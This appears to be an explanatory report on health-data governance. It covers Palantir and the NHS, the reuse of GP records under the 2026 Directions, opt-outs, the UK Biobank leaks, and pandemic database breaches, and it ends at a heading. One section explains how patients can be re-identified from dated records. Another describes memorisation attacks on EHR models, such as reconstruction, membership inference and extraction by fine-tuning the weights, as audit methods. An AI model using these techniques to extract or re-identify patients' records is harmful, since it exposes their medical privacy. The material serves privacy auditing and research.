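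Campbell reads the note as evidence that Palantir knew how sensitive the proposal was and chose to make it in private. The messages support that reading, but they don't show that ministers agreed to the proposal. Nor do they show a plan to move GP records in secret, since the advice was to explain the change publicly. Suppliers ordinarily ask for more work, but Palantir's commercial interest in widening the platform still matters because the 2023 commitment was a statement to parliament, which a later minister can withdraw.

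The limit may already be weakening locally. GP practices can agree to put their records on a regional board's version of the platform. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), an opinion piece by a trainee GP, cites a report by the campaigning health charity Medact. According to that report, analysts at some boards say managers have told them to load GP data without the practices' explicit consent, relying on vague wording in older agreements. The analysts are unnamed, and their accounts would need confirming board by board.

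Two parliamentary committees recommended ending Palantir's NHS contract. The Commons science and technology committee urged ministers to use the break point in March 2027 and either build a replacement or find a British supplier (UK Parliament, 2026, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*). On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would instead extend the contract for two years, to 2029, and start looking for a successor in the second half of 2027. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", but did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). By 2029 Palantir will have supplied the system, which began as an emergency purchase, for nine years.

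### A second purpose for England's GP records

In February 2026 the Health Secretary signed the GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026, which cover GDPPR, England's pandemic extract of GP records. GPES is the GP extraction service that gathers the data. According to Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, a paper for NHS England's board, NHS England could previously share the records only for COVID-19 research. The new Directions also require it to share them for other health research, under certain conditions.

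A study can receive records only about its own participants. Each participant, or someone acting for them, must have explicitly agreed to share data with that study for health research. A study can also receive the record of a participant who lacks the mental capacity to decide, if the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows the research.

UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England are seeking approval to receive the data. UK Biobank follows about 500,000 volunteers and holds their genetic, lifestyle and imaging data. Our Future Health is a newer, larger study of the same type. Genomics England, a government-owned company, sequences patients' genomes. Before receiving any data, each must meet published criteria, including a rule that outside researchers may use the records only inside a secure data environment. Each must also sign an agreement with NHS England, which will publish the details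 in its register.

NHS England audited how the three studies had obtained consent and found the process satisfactory. A separate group reviewed the audits and was also satisfied. Its members included the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, and representatives of the BMA and the RCGP.

NHS England's duty to comply began on 10 February. On 11 February it sent every GP practice a notice requiring them to provide, for the new purpose, data that NHS England already had, but told them they did not need to do anything. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) therefore refers to data that it will have "collected and disseminated", although practices sent no new records.

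### The argument over the COVID-only promise

The government's first argument is that volunteers had agreed to let researchers see their GP records, nearly two decades ago in UK Biobank's case, but for many of them this had never happened. Each practice controls its own records, so UK Biobank had to ask thousands of practices to release them. Pulse's *Government poised to allow GP patient data access beyond ‘pandemic only’ scope* reports that in 2023 the BMA refused to back UK Biobank's campaign for practices to do so. The Directions use an existing copy of the records and spare practices from answering requests one at a time.

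Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, supported the plan. She told Digital Health News that the consent reviews gave her confidence in the three programmes, and she understood that reusing the existing dataset was the most pragmatic and cost-effective route (*Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*, 2025). Her endorsement carries more weight than most because her job is to protect patients' confidentiality and she is not running a study herself.

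medConfidential objected to the way the government had changed the promise. GPs had told their patients in 2020 that the data were for the pandemic only. Because the notice asked for no action, Sam Smith of medConfidential told Pulse, practices would go on giving patients a statement that the department knew to be untrue. Smith called this a "quiet bait and switch", much as Teo Yi-Ling had said of TraceTogether. Katie Bramall, who chairs the BMA's GP committee for England, said that hiding a new purpose behind an existing collection "paves the way for future uses which are less restrictive".

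The two sides also disagree about whether the government consulted doctors. The department said that in April 2025 it had shared a draft with the joint committee on GP computer systems, along with papers making clear that practices would not need to act. The committee said the department had not followed the established procedure. The BMA argued that this was a new flow of data, so practices had to know about it and agree to it. This is consistent with its representative's approval of the consent reviews, because volunteers can give valid consent even if the practices that control their records have had no say.

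medConfidential overstated its case after the Directions came into force. In medConfidential's *The Biobank Direction* (2025), which it updated in February 2026, it wrote that the Health Secretary could now use the pandemic dataset however he chose. The Directions allow nothing so wide. The same page notes that GP opt-outs still apply, so anyone who had told their practice not to share their records should remain outside the scheme.

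The new use is close to what the volunteers signed up for, so the objection is weak in their case. It is stronger for everyone else in the dataset. Their records stay where they were, but the COVID-only limit lasted only until a minister signed another direction, which did not require a vote in parliament. A future minister could use the same power for people who have not consented to anything. The government could have answered much of this objection by telling patients plainly that the rule had changed and for whom. It had reason to be nervous about doing so, because its last big announcement about GP data had gone very badly.

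### What reuse has achieved

The best evidence for using health records in research comes from the pandemic. RECOVERY, a trial that Oxford researchers ran in NHS hospitals, tested several existing drugs against COVID-19. Staff entered patients through a short online form, a computer assigned treatments at random, and the researchers used linked health service records and a single follow-up form to learn who had died. This required little enough work that overstretched hospitals could enrol thousands of patients.

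The trial produced a result on dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, within about three months. It compared 2,104 patients given the drug with 4,321 given usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care, or about one death avoided for every eight patients treated. The benefit was smaller for patients who were on oxygen but not ventilated, and patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit. A small trial could easily have missed these differences, and doctors might have given the drug to patients it would not help. In March 2021 NHS England estimated that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide.

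Other studies used linked records alone. In 2020 researchers using OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing GP records where they are already stored, studied 17 million adults and nearly 11,000 deaths linked to COVID-19. They found higher death rates among Black and South Asian people and in poorer areas, and other illnesses explained only a small part of the difference. The consortium that later housed Foresight linked GDPPR to hospital, test and death records and, with similar Welsh data, studied 48 million adults. It found that heart attacks, strokes and other arterial clots were about 22 times as frequent in the week after a COVID-19 diagnosis as in people without one, and still about a third more frequent after six months. The first figure is probably too high, because hospitals tested patients who came in with a heart attack or stroke, but this is less likely to explain the later figure.

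All these studies kept to the terms on which the data was collected. RECOVERY's patients or their representatives had agreed to take part, and the record studies were about COVID-19. The studies show how useful linked records can be, and the case for wider reuse is that the same methods would work on other diseases. Cathie Sudlow, who led the government-commissioned review of health data in 2024, said that researchers could get the data for COVID-19 but not for cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes or dementia. Patients have at least as much reason to want good research on the illnesses most of them will die from as on COVID-19. The review found that complex and inefficient procedures could delay or prevent hundreds of studies.

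GP records are especially valuable for studying conditions that rarely put people in hospital. If a volunteer's GP has treated her for depression and arthritis for 20 years but she has never been admitted to hospital, a study that uses only hospital records will count her as healthy. Before the Directions, the general-purpose GP data in UK Biobank covered about 230,000 of its 500,000 volunteers. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the change a game changer in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to government announcement on GP data from volunteers being shared*. Several of the experts quoted there run or help govern organisations that stand to gain, and none of them put a number on the expected benefit, but anyone can check that the gap in the data is real.

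### The 2021 opt-outs

On 12 May 2021 the government announced General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a permanent national collection of coded GP records for uses well beyond COVID-19. Patients would be included unless they objected by 23 June. Campaigners urged people to opt out, and more than a million did. The government then paused the plan to consult the public, according to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, an article on a pilot study of people's reasons for refusing.

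Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June. The share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%, and among people in their forties it more than doubled. Rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham and showed no clear link to poverty. The national rate did not fall after the plan was paused. It was 5.39% that November and 5.40% three years later, according to NHS England's *national data opt out*.

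Opt-outs can damage research by making studies smaller. Tazare and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of 10 million adults that has an 80% chance of detecting a 22% rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. At today's opt-out rate, the loss is slight.

Bias is the more serious worry, because people do not opt out at random. If patients with anxiety and patients with a rare cancer are both more likely than others to withdraw their records, the two conditions can appear connected in the remaining data when they are not. Researchers may then warn anxious patients about a risk that does not exist. They can't measure this distortion, because they would need the withdrawn records to do so.

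medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that if opt-outs through GPs had materially affected research, scientists would have noticed it in the pandemic dataset and said so loudly. This is reasonable evidence against a large loss of power, which would be obvious. It is poor evidence against bias, for the reason Tazare and colleagues give. Nor can the pandemic dataset, which was exempt from the national opt-out, show what the million national opt-outs of 2021 did to other research.

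Opting out does not always mean opposing research. Understanding Patient Data (2026), a group that studies public attitudes, reviewed more than 100 sources and found that support for using health data often exceeds 85% if people see a public benefit and trust whoever holds the data. In its *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 41% of those comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out. Only about one patient in twenty nationally has opted out, so many people evidently believe they have when they have not. medConfidential puts their share at 20% of the public. If they found out, the official rate could rise sharply without any change in people's views.

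The arguments over Palantir have led to a smaller wave of opt-outs. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Frith wrote to a parliamentary committee in August 2026 that about 20,000 people had opted out when NHS England announced the FDP in 2023, and about 60,000 more in the four months before the letter. The recent rise is less than a twentieth of the number who opted out in June 2021 alone. Frith blamed media interest, but also admitted worrying that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share their data. The letter puts the opt-out rate before the 2021 plan below 1%, but Tazare and colleagues calculated 2.77% from the health service's figures for the end of May 2021. Their figure is more reliable, and it means nearly 1.7 million people had already opted out before most of the 2021 campaign took effect.

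## Identifying patients in de-identified records and in AI models

About 95% of patients in England have not opted out, so their pseudonymised records remain in national datasets. Someone who knows a few facts about a patient can often still find the right record, because a long medical history usually contains a unique combination of dates. If an AI model is trained on such histories, someone using the model might also be able to extract a particular patient's details.

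### Why a linked history is nearly unique

During the Foresight dispute, medConfidential argued that the dates of a woman's three births would pick out her row in the data. A short calculation supports this. It assumes that 3 million women in a dataset each have exactly three recorded births, that the birth dates are independent and spread evenly over 20 years (7,305 days), and that an attacker knows one woman's three dates exactly.

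Another woman's births can match those dates in six orders, so the chance that she shares all three is 6 ÷ 7,305³. Multiplying by 3 million gives the expected number of other women who share them, about 0.00005. The attacker would have to search for roughly 22,000 mothers before expecting to find one such match.

Rounding the dates to months makes the women much harder to identify. Twenty years contain 240 months, so each woman would share her combination with about 1.3 others on average (6 ÷ 240³ × 3 million). But about 27% of the women would still have a unique combination.

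The assumption that birth dates are independent is the least realistic, since most mothers have their children a few years apart. If first births fall evenly over 20 years and each later child is born one to five years after the last, the expected number of lookalikes rises to about 0.0002 with exact dates and 5.4 with months. Some dates in medical records are also a few days off. Under the original assumptions, an attacker who accepted any date within three days of the true one would still expect only about 0.016 lookalikes.

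Even if birth months alone don't identify a patient, one more fact can. GDPPR includes vaccination codes, and some people announced their first COVID-19 vaccination on social media the same day. If women with the same three birth months had their first doses spread evenly over 30 days, knowing the day would reduce the 1.3 lookalikes to about 0.04. A history with dozens of dated entries contains many more facts that an attacker could use this way.

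Location data can also single people out. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them, and making the places and times less precise reduced that share only slowly. Governments gathered the same type of data during the pandemic, in check-in logs and phone-mast records.

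Organisations that release data often reply that their dataset covers only part of the population, so a matching record may belong to a stranger while the person the attacker wants is not in the data at all. Partial coverage does protect people when the attacker knows only vague facts about them. In a small random sample of the 3 million mothers, a record that matched on birth months would belong to the right woman a little over 40% of the time, but one that matched on exact dates would be hers more than 99.9% of the time.

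In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and de Montjoye published a method for estimating, from an incomplete dataset alone, how likely a match between a record and a person is to be correct. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. GDPPR covers almost every GP practice in England, so incompleteness gives its patients little protection.

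A unique record has no name on it, so to identify the patient someone must already know matching facts and have access to the data. This is why the legal test for anonymised data is based on the means a person is reasonably likely to use. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) overstates the danger by claiming that anyone who knows anything about a person can read the rest of their record. Knowing only that a woman has three children would leave 3 million candidates. But her relatives, her former partner and many of her colleagues know when the children were born, which narrows the search much further.

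### UK Biobank's exposures in 2026

UK Biobank is one of the three studies seeking GP records from the pandemic collection. On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had repeatedly published its volunteers' data on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers had accidentally uploaded the data with it. Rocher and Morley write in a BMJ editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

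A newspaper reporter found a volunteer's hospital diagnoses, with her permission, using her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

A rough calculation shows why a few details were enough to identify one woman. If the birth months of 500,000 volunteers were spread evenly over 30 years, about 1,400 volunteers would share any given month, and about 700 of those would be women. If one in 20 had had a particular operation, 35 women would remain. With 20 years of records, an average of only 0.15 women besides the one the reporter was looking for would have had the operation in the same month.

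In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins told volunteers that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because the woman had supplied the information herself. He also wrote that in 14 years UK Biobank had found no evidence that anyone had identified a volunteer against their will. Rocher and Morley replied that individual records in data like these are often unique, and that under British law, calling them "de-identified" therefore does not determine how much protection they need.

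Rocher and Morley make the stronger argument. Collins is right that a match needs outside information, but friends, employers and former partners commonly know a person's birthday and major operations. The woman's consent made the test ethical but did not affect how difficult it was. Collins also understated the result by saying the newspaper had established that she was a participant, when its search had also found her diagnoses. The absence of known cases is weak evidence, because someone who privately looked up a neighbour would have no reason to report it.

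Besides deleting names, UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth, the hospital that admitted a patient, doctors' free-text notes and rare occupations, according to a report by an oversight committee of its board (UK Biobank, 2026). It also blurs the faces in brain scans. It gives location only to the nearest square kilometre or small neighbourhood, never both for the same project, and widens the square to ten kilometres in thinly populated areas. These measures make it harder to find a volunteer by address or appearance, but they don't remove the diagnosis dates, which are the most useful part of the data for studying disease and also the easiest to match.

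On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the study. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers. One of the three described tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses.

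UK Biobank traced the data through the coded identifiers in the sellers' screenshots and samples. A postgraduate student at the Second Xiangya Hospital and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had each used a colleague's login to take data off UK Biobank's online research platform. Investigators had not explained how identifiers issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital came to appear in the remaining listing. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the institutions and closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April.

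The platform was supposed to prevent this. Since August 2024 UK Biobank had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable. But researchers still needed to export their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained volunteers' records. The committee believes the people responsible modified the data and exported them this way. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight must continue after a researcher has passed the initial review.

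UK Biobank believes the sellers made no sales, but a contractor working for it obtained one dataset of individual records through the listings, so at least one seller could deliver. The committee admits that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it had little chance to check. Its independent risk adviser said that without the tip-off UK Biobank might never have known.

Older copies of the data are a larger problem than the three listings. From 2012 until 2024, UK Biobank sent data to approved researchers to keep on their own computers, and about 1,500 institutions received copies. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted the data. Any remaining copy could end up on a public website, and UK Biobank has no technical way to erase it.

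The exposures did not include the pandemic GP records, because UK Biobank has agreed with NHS England not to release them until it can check what researchers take away. In *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), medConfidential asks what the Health Secretary knew about the study's problems when he signed the Directions that February. The question is reasonable, since UK Biobank had been finding volunteers' data online since 2022.

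Few volunteers withdrew because of the Xianyu listings. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed their withdrawal. In mid-November, researchers were still waiting for UK Biobank's platform to reopen. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported that an outside security company had approved the platform, and that UK Biobank needed permission from the government and the bodies that control the health service's data before reopening it in stages.

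### How researchers test whether a model has retained a patient

The oversight committee also saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on volunteers' records to reproduce them. File checks would not catch this risk.

A model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, mostly capture general patterns in the training records, such as the tendency of diabetes to precede kidney disease. They can also capture details of particular records, which researchers call memorisation, even though the model does not store the records as a file.

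Memorisation is hard to measure in health data because a good model is supposed to infer what is wrong with a patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a model should suggest tuberculosis. But it should not suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain only because the patient with that history in the training data had it.

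There are several ways to look for memorisation, and each needs its own method of ruling out ordinary prediction.

- **Reconstruction.** The tester gives the model the start of a real record and counts how much of the rest it reproduces. Illnesses follow common courses, so the tester repeats the exercise with held-out patients, whose records the developers kept out of training. For them the model can only predict. Better results on training patients suggest memorisation.
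- **Attribute disclosure.** The tester looks for one sensitive fact, such as a depression diagnosis, after deleting it from the prompt. Again the tester can compare training patients with held-out ones, or use a prompt that says almost nothing about the patient's health. Another check is to change an identifying detail, such as age. If a small change makes the diagnosis vanish, the model may have been relying on one person's record.
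- **Membership inference.** The attacker already has somebody's record and tries to tell whether it was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model gives it an unusually high probability. The comparison with held-out records is the whole of the test, so ordinary prediction confuses it less. What an attacker gains depends on the dataset.
- **Canary test.** Before training, the developers plant a random label in each record, much as miners once carried a bird to warn them of gas. Nothing in a person's medical history can predict the toss of a coin. If the model does better than chance at recovering the labels of training patients, it must have retained something about those patients.

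The canary test gives the clearest separation, but it measures how well a model retains an artificial label, which may differ from how well it retains a real diagnosis.

### Six tests on EHRMamba2

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that can summarise a patient's history and generate its continuation. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public research database of de-identified records from one American hospital. The testers could therefore see the training data, which is rarely possible with health models. They tested only what an outsider could do by prompting the model.

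They first asked the model to continue the records of 3,000 training patients for 100 codes. It started from no information, from the patient's age, or from the first 10, 20 or 50 codes. They measured how far each continuation was from the real record, counting two drugs for the same condition as closer than two unrelated drugs and penalising events that came at the wrong time. The continuations were closer to the real records when the model received more information. But the closest matches were short records full of routine laboratory tests, often with normal results. The model also produced rare codes less often than they occur in real records.

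The testers chose substance abuse, mental illness, and infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis as the sensitive diagnoses. They scored the model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Given only a patient's age, the model scored between 0.55 and 0.62. With 50 codes, it scored between 0.72 and 0.75.

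The researchers then flagged every patient for whom the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the generated futures. With age alone, they flagged nobody. With fifty codes, they flagged 387 cases across the three groups. For mental illness, 72% of the flags were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis.

Some of these correct guesses were clearly reasonable medical inferences. The model suggested HIV for a patient whose prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with the virus. The testers were more worried by its predictions for a 48-year-old who had gone to the emergency department after a history of falls and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated for that patient, and the testers counted this as a failure because the prompt contained no clear sign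 of it. A doctor might also suspect alcohol abuse, so the example is ambiguous.

To investigate flagged cases, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. In the two cases they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general trend. They also tested the method on a toy model built to memorise one pattern. The digit that signalled memorisation appeared in every sequence that began with the original pattern, but in only about 2.5% of sequences after they changed the first digit, so the method works when memorisation is strong.

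Testers tried to tell whether patients' records had been used to train the model, a test called membership inference. Across 10,000 samples, they found a slight but not statistically significant difference between training and test patients, even though they used up to 1,024 entries from each record. Attempts to extract sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summaries of patients did little better than chance.

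Patients with unusual records would be most at risk of identification under the uniqueness calculation. The testers prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two prompts raised concern, one containing a code for sedative dependence and the other a code for a mild manic episode. These codes already indicated the sensitive condition, so the model had little left to disclose. The tests found no memorised cases among patients over 85, who made up about 5% of the database.

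The study's main weakness is that it reports scores for sensitive diagnoses without comparable scores for patients the model had never seen. The rise in AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.74 for infectious disease could therefore come entirely from ordinary prediction.

### Random labels in 228,508 records

A year later, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London made the missing comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained their own model on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held out about 28,500 for comparison. The model works in the same general way as Foresight but is small by current standards, with 49.5 million weights. They tested it early in training, at its best point, and at the end of a four-day run.

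The reconstruction test used 3,000 patients from the training data and 3,000 held out of it. The model received up to 400 entries from each record and predicted the next 100. Its accuracy rose with prompt length in both groups. With prompts of 320 to 400 entries, the best and final versions of the model were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on the training patients, or less than one extra correct entry per hundred.

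The researchers designed the depression test to simulate an attacker who can single out a patient but knows little about their health. They took 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients, all with a depression diagnosis, and prompted the model with the shortest opening section of each record that no other training patient shared. They generated 20 continuations per patient, or 6,000 per group. They repeated this at the best point for similar patients who had never had the diagnosis.

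| Test | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Depression appears, patients with the diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Depression appears, patients without it | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Random label recovered, early in training (AUROC) | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Random label recovered, best point (AUROC) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Random label recovered, model overfit to 1,000 patients (AUROC) | 1.000 | 0.500 |

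The model mentioned depression more often for patients who had it than for patients who did not. It did so just as often for patients held out of its training data, so it was weakly predicting depression from the opening of the record and revealed nothing extra about the patients it was trained on. The differences between training and held-out patients, measured early and late in training, were also small enough to be due to chance.

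Stibbe and colleagues point out that this does not rule out memorisation. A short prompt gives the model little information, and for about a third of the patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after the thousandth entry, which many continuations would not have reached.

For the canary test, the researchers trained a second model in the same way, except that they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. They then showed the model each record without its label and measured which label it favoured. The AUROC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best point and stayed there. It remained at chance for held-out patients. The labels barely affected the model's medical predictions, so its results are a fair guide to the first model.

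An average of 0.549 could mean that the model retained a little about many patients or a lot about a few. To find out which, the researchers gave each patient a score, μ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, A or B. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means certainty in the correct label and −1 means certainty in the wrong one. Without memorisation, scores should be positive as often as negative.

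At the best point, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1 and 22,311 scored below −0.1. The difference of 8,218 patients, or 3.6% of the training set, is too large to be due to chance. But only one patient scored above 0.5, which corresponds to 75% confidence in the correct label, and one scored below −0.5. An attacker looking at the model's preferences could not tell which patients it had retained information about and which it had labeled correctly by chance.

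The overfit control shows that the test could have detected more severe memorization. The researchers deliberately trained a model on 1,000 patients for far too long, and it recovered almost every label, with 979 patients above 0.5, but did no better than chance on held-out patients. A model of this type can therefore memorize individual patients almost perfectly if it is trained on few enough records for long enough.

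### What this means for a national model

The two studies give reason to doubt that a stranger could enter a few facts about someone into a well-trained model and get back the rest of that person's record. Both teams could inspect the training data of the models they tested, so their findings don't depend on developers' assurances. The leakage they measured was tiny compared with that from the GitHub file, which gave any reader the diagnoses and dates of 400,000 people.

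Neither result transfers directly to a model trained on a whole country. A national dataset has about 250 times as many patients as MIMIC-IV, and with more data, each record usually has less influence on the model. But developers with more data tend to build larger models, which can retain more detail. Linked national datasets may also record the same event several times, for example in GP, hospital and prescribing data. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel showed in 2022 that language models are far more likely to reproduce text that appears repeatedly in their training data. Stibbe and colleagues call for canary tests that vary model size, dataset size and length of training. Such tests would show which of these effects is stronger.

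Both studies also used records from one American hospital. Hospital patients have many laboratory results over a few days, whereas a GP record can run for decades with a few entries a year. It is not obvious which kind of record a model would memorise more easily.

Averages can hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose a model strongly retained the data of one patient in 100,000. A dataset the size of MIMIC-IV would contain about two such patients, and a test on 300 or 3,000 patients would almost certainly miss both. A population of 57 million would contain 570. They would probably be people with rare diseases or unusual histories, and the Foresight team said it used everyone's records partly to include such people. The canary test covered every training patient and found nobody who stood out, but it checked for a common kind of label, not a diagnosis that appears once in the data.

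The attacks were also fairly simple. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model from outside, and they describe their tests as a non-exhaustive starting point. Someone with a copy of the weights could try more, such as training the model further to extract what it has retained. Who can use a model, and whether they can copy it, therefore matter as much as a good test result.

Membership inference is less of a risk at national scale. If nearly everyone in England is in the training data, an attacker learns almost nothing by finding out that a particular person is in it. The risk would be much greater for a model trained only on an HIV clinic's patients, or on people who had been in hospital with COVID-19.

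A model can also harm someone without memorising anything. If an insurer gave a model 50 entries from an applicant's record and it correctly predicted a mental illness, the applicant would lose some privacy whether or not the model had been trained on their data. Both studies treat accurate prediction from relevant facts as intended behaviour. That is the right standard for auditing memorisation, but it leaves out a use that many patients would object to. The only protection against that use is to limit who may query the model and for what purpose.

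Developers must plant the canary labels before training begins, so those who have already trained a national model without them would have to train a second one to run the test. They must also apply differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the weights, from the first patient record used in training. Stibbe and colleagues want tests that work on existing models. Until someone develops good ones, the developers of such a model can show that particular attacks fail, but not that it contains no patient's details.

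## Leaks and criminal hacking of pandemic databases

Most of the pandemic databases that leaked between 2020 and 2023 still contained names, phone numbers and identity numbers, so anyone who obtained them could see whom each record described. UK Biobank, by contrast, had replaced its volunteers' names with codes before strangers obtained their records. The strength of the evidence varies widely from case to case, because sellers of stolen data often exaggerate and governments often play leaks down.

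| Case | People | Data | How long exposed | Confirmed or claimed | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, GGD, 2020–21 | About 1,250 known victims; up to 6.5 million in the systems | Addresses, citizen service numbers, other personal details | Months | Confirmed | One sale; two threatened journalists' details passed on |
| Brazil, leaked passwords, 2020 | Over 16 million | Taxpayer numbers, addresses, phone numbers, illnesses | Almost a month | Found by journalists | None |
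| Brazil, ministry website, 2020 | 243 million, living and dead | Personal information | At least six months | Found by journalists | None |
| Indonesia, eHAC, 2021 | About 1.3 million | Identity and passport details, travel, test results | At least 40 days | Found by researchers; cyber agency admitted a potential exposure | None |
| Paris, AP-HP, 2021 | 1.4 million | Names, social security numbers, contact details, test results | Up to a year | Confirmed | Files posted on a download site |
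| Italy, Lazio, 2021 | About 6 million in the data centre | Health and personal data | Systems down for days | Attack confirmed; theft of records not shown | Vaccine booking stopped |
| Shanghai, health code, 2022 | 48.5 million claimed | Names, phone and identity numbers, code status | Unknown | Seller's claim; 11 people confirmed their entries | None |
| India, CoWIN, 2023 | Unknown | Vaccination registration details | Unknown | Partly checked by journalists; government denied a direct breach | Politicians' details open to a bot's users |
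| India, ICMR, 2023 | 815 million claimed | Names, phone numbers, addresses, Aadhaar and passport numbers | Unknown | Sellers' claim; officials matched 50 records | None |

### Call-centre staff in the Netherlands

The Dutch municipal health services, known as the GGD, used CoronIT for test appointments and HPZone Lite for contact tracing. On 25 January 2021 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported a widespread trade in data from both systems. Sellers had been advertising for months in large chat groups on Telegram, Snapchat and Wickr, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The GGD confirmed the theft and apologised. According to NDTV, the GGD said the data came from the core tracing system and was unrelated to a tracking app, whose privacy had received close scrutiny.

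The security expert Schneier (2021), in *Dutch Insider Attack on COVID-19 Data*, warned that remote call-centre work brings extra risks. According to a reader's translation of the Dutch coverage, posted under his article, about 26,000 people could use CoronIT. The law firm CMS, in its summary *Netherlands court dismisses mass damage claims in data protection case*, reports that some 35,000 staff had access to the GGD's systems. Staff could also use an export function to download lists of people who had taken tests, as the blogger Dissent (2021) noted in *Nl*, based on Dutch reports.

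In September 2021 a court sentenced two call-centre workers, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Judge hands down jail and community service for data theft GGD* (2021). The 21-year-old had 62 photographs of personal data on his phone and a spreadsheet covering another 36 people on his laptop. He had posted 230 advertisements but told the court he had made only one sale, for €50 in Bitcoin. He received ten months in prison, half of it suspended. The 23-year-old sold nothing. He looked up 20 people, sent a friend the details of some well-known ones, and passed on the data of two crime journalists who had received serious threats. The court held this heavily against him and gave him 60 days, 34 of them suspended, and 180 hours of community service. A leaked address could have put either journalist in danger, so the number of victims is a poor measure of the harm.

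The number of victims is also disputed. GGD (2022) wrote that a year of police work had identified about 1,250 victims, whom GGD paid, but had found no large files or trade in them. RTL Nieuws had reported in August 2021 that there were many more victims, and that the authorities had never contacted some of them.

The foundation ICAM sued the health ministry, the GGD and related bodies in March 2023. It wanted €500 for everyone affected, up to 6.5 million people, and €1,500 for those who could prove theft, according to NL Times' *Dutch government sued for compensation over GGD Covid data theft* (2023). The €500 payments alone could total more than €3 billion. Douwe Linders, a lawyer for the foundation quoted by Computable, said staff and experts had warned of misuse for months.

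ICAM's claim failed in stages (Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Proces-verbaal van de mondelinge uitspraak van 9 juni 2026* (2026)). In July 2024 the judges refused to hear the claims for money. Most people in the systems could say only that they feared misuse, and the judges read EU case law as requiring actual damage. Most of the known victims had accepted the GGD's payment and given up further claims, and ICAM could not show that it represented the few who were left. On 9 June 2026 the judges also rejected ICAM's request for a declaration that the authorities had broken the law, because they saw too little sign that anyone could use it to recover a loss. They ordered ICAM to pay about €92,000 in costs.

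The judges therefore never decided whether the GGD's security had been unlawful. Their view of when fear counts as damage is strict but defensible. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, but that the claimant must prove it. This is very hard to do for millions of people at once.

The GGD's umbrella organisation told the court that repeated searches of the dark web had found nothing in more than four years. This is good evidence that nobody dumped the whole database online, but small private sales could have gone unnoticed, because people who receive a threatening visit or a fraudulent call seldom learn how the perpetrator got their details.

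### Passwords and open servers in Brazil and Indonesia

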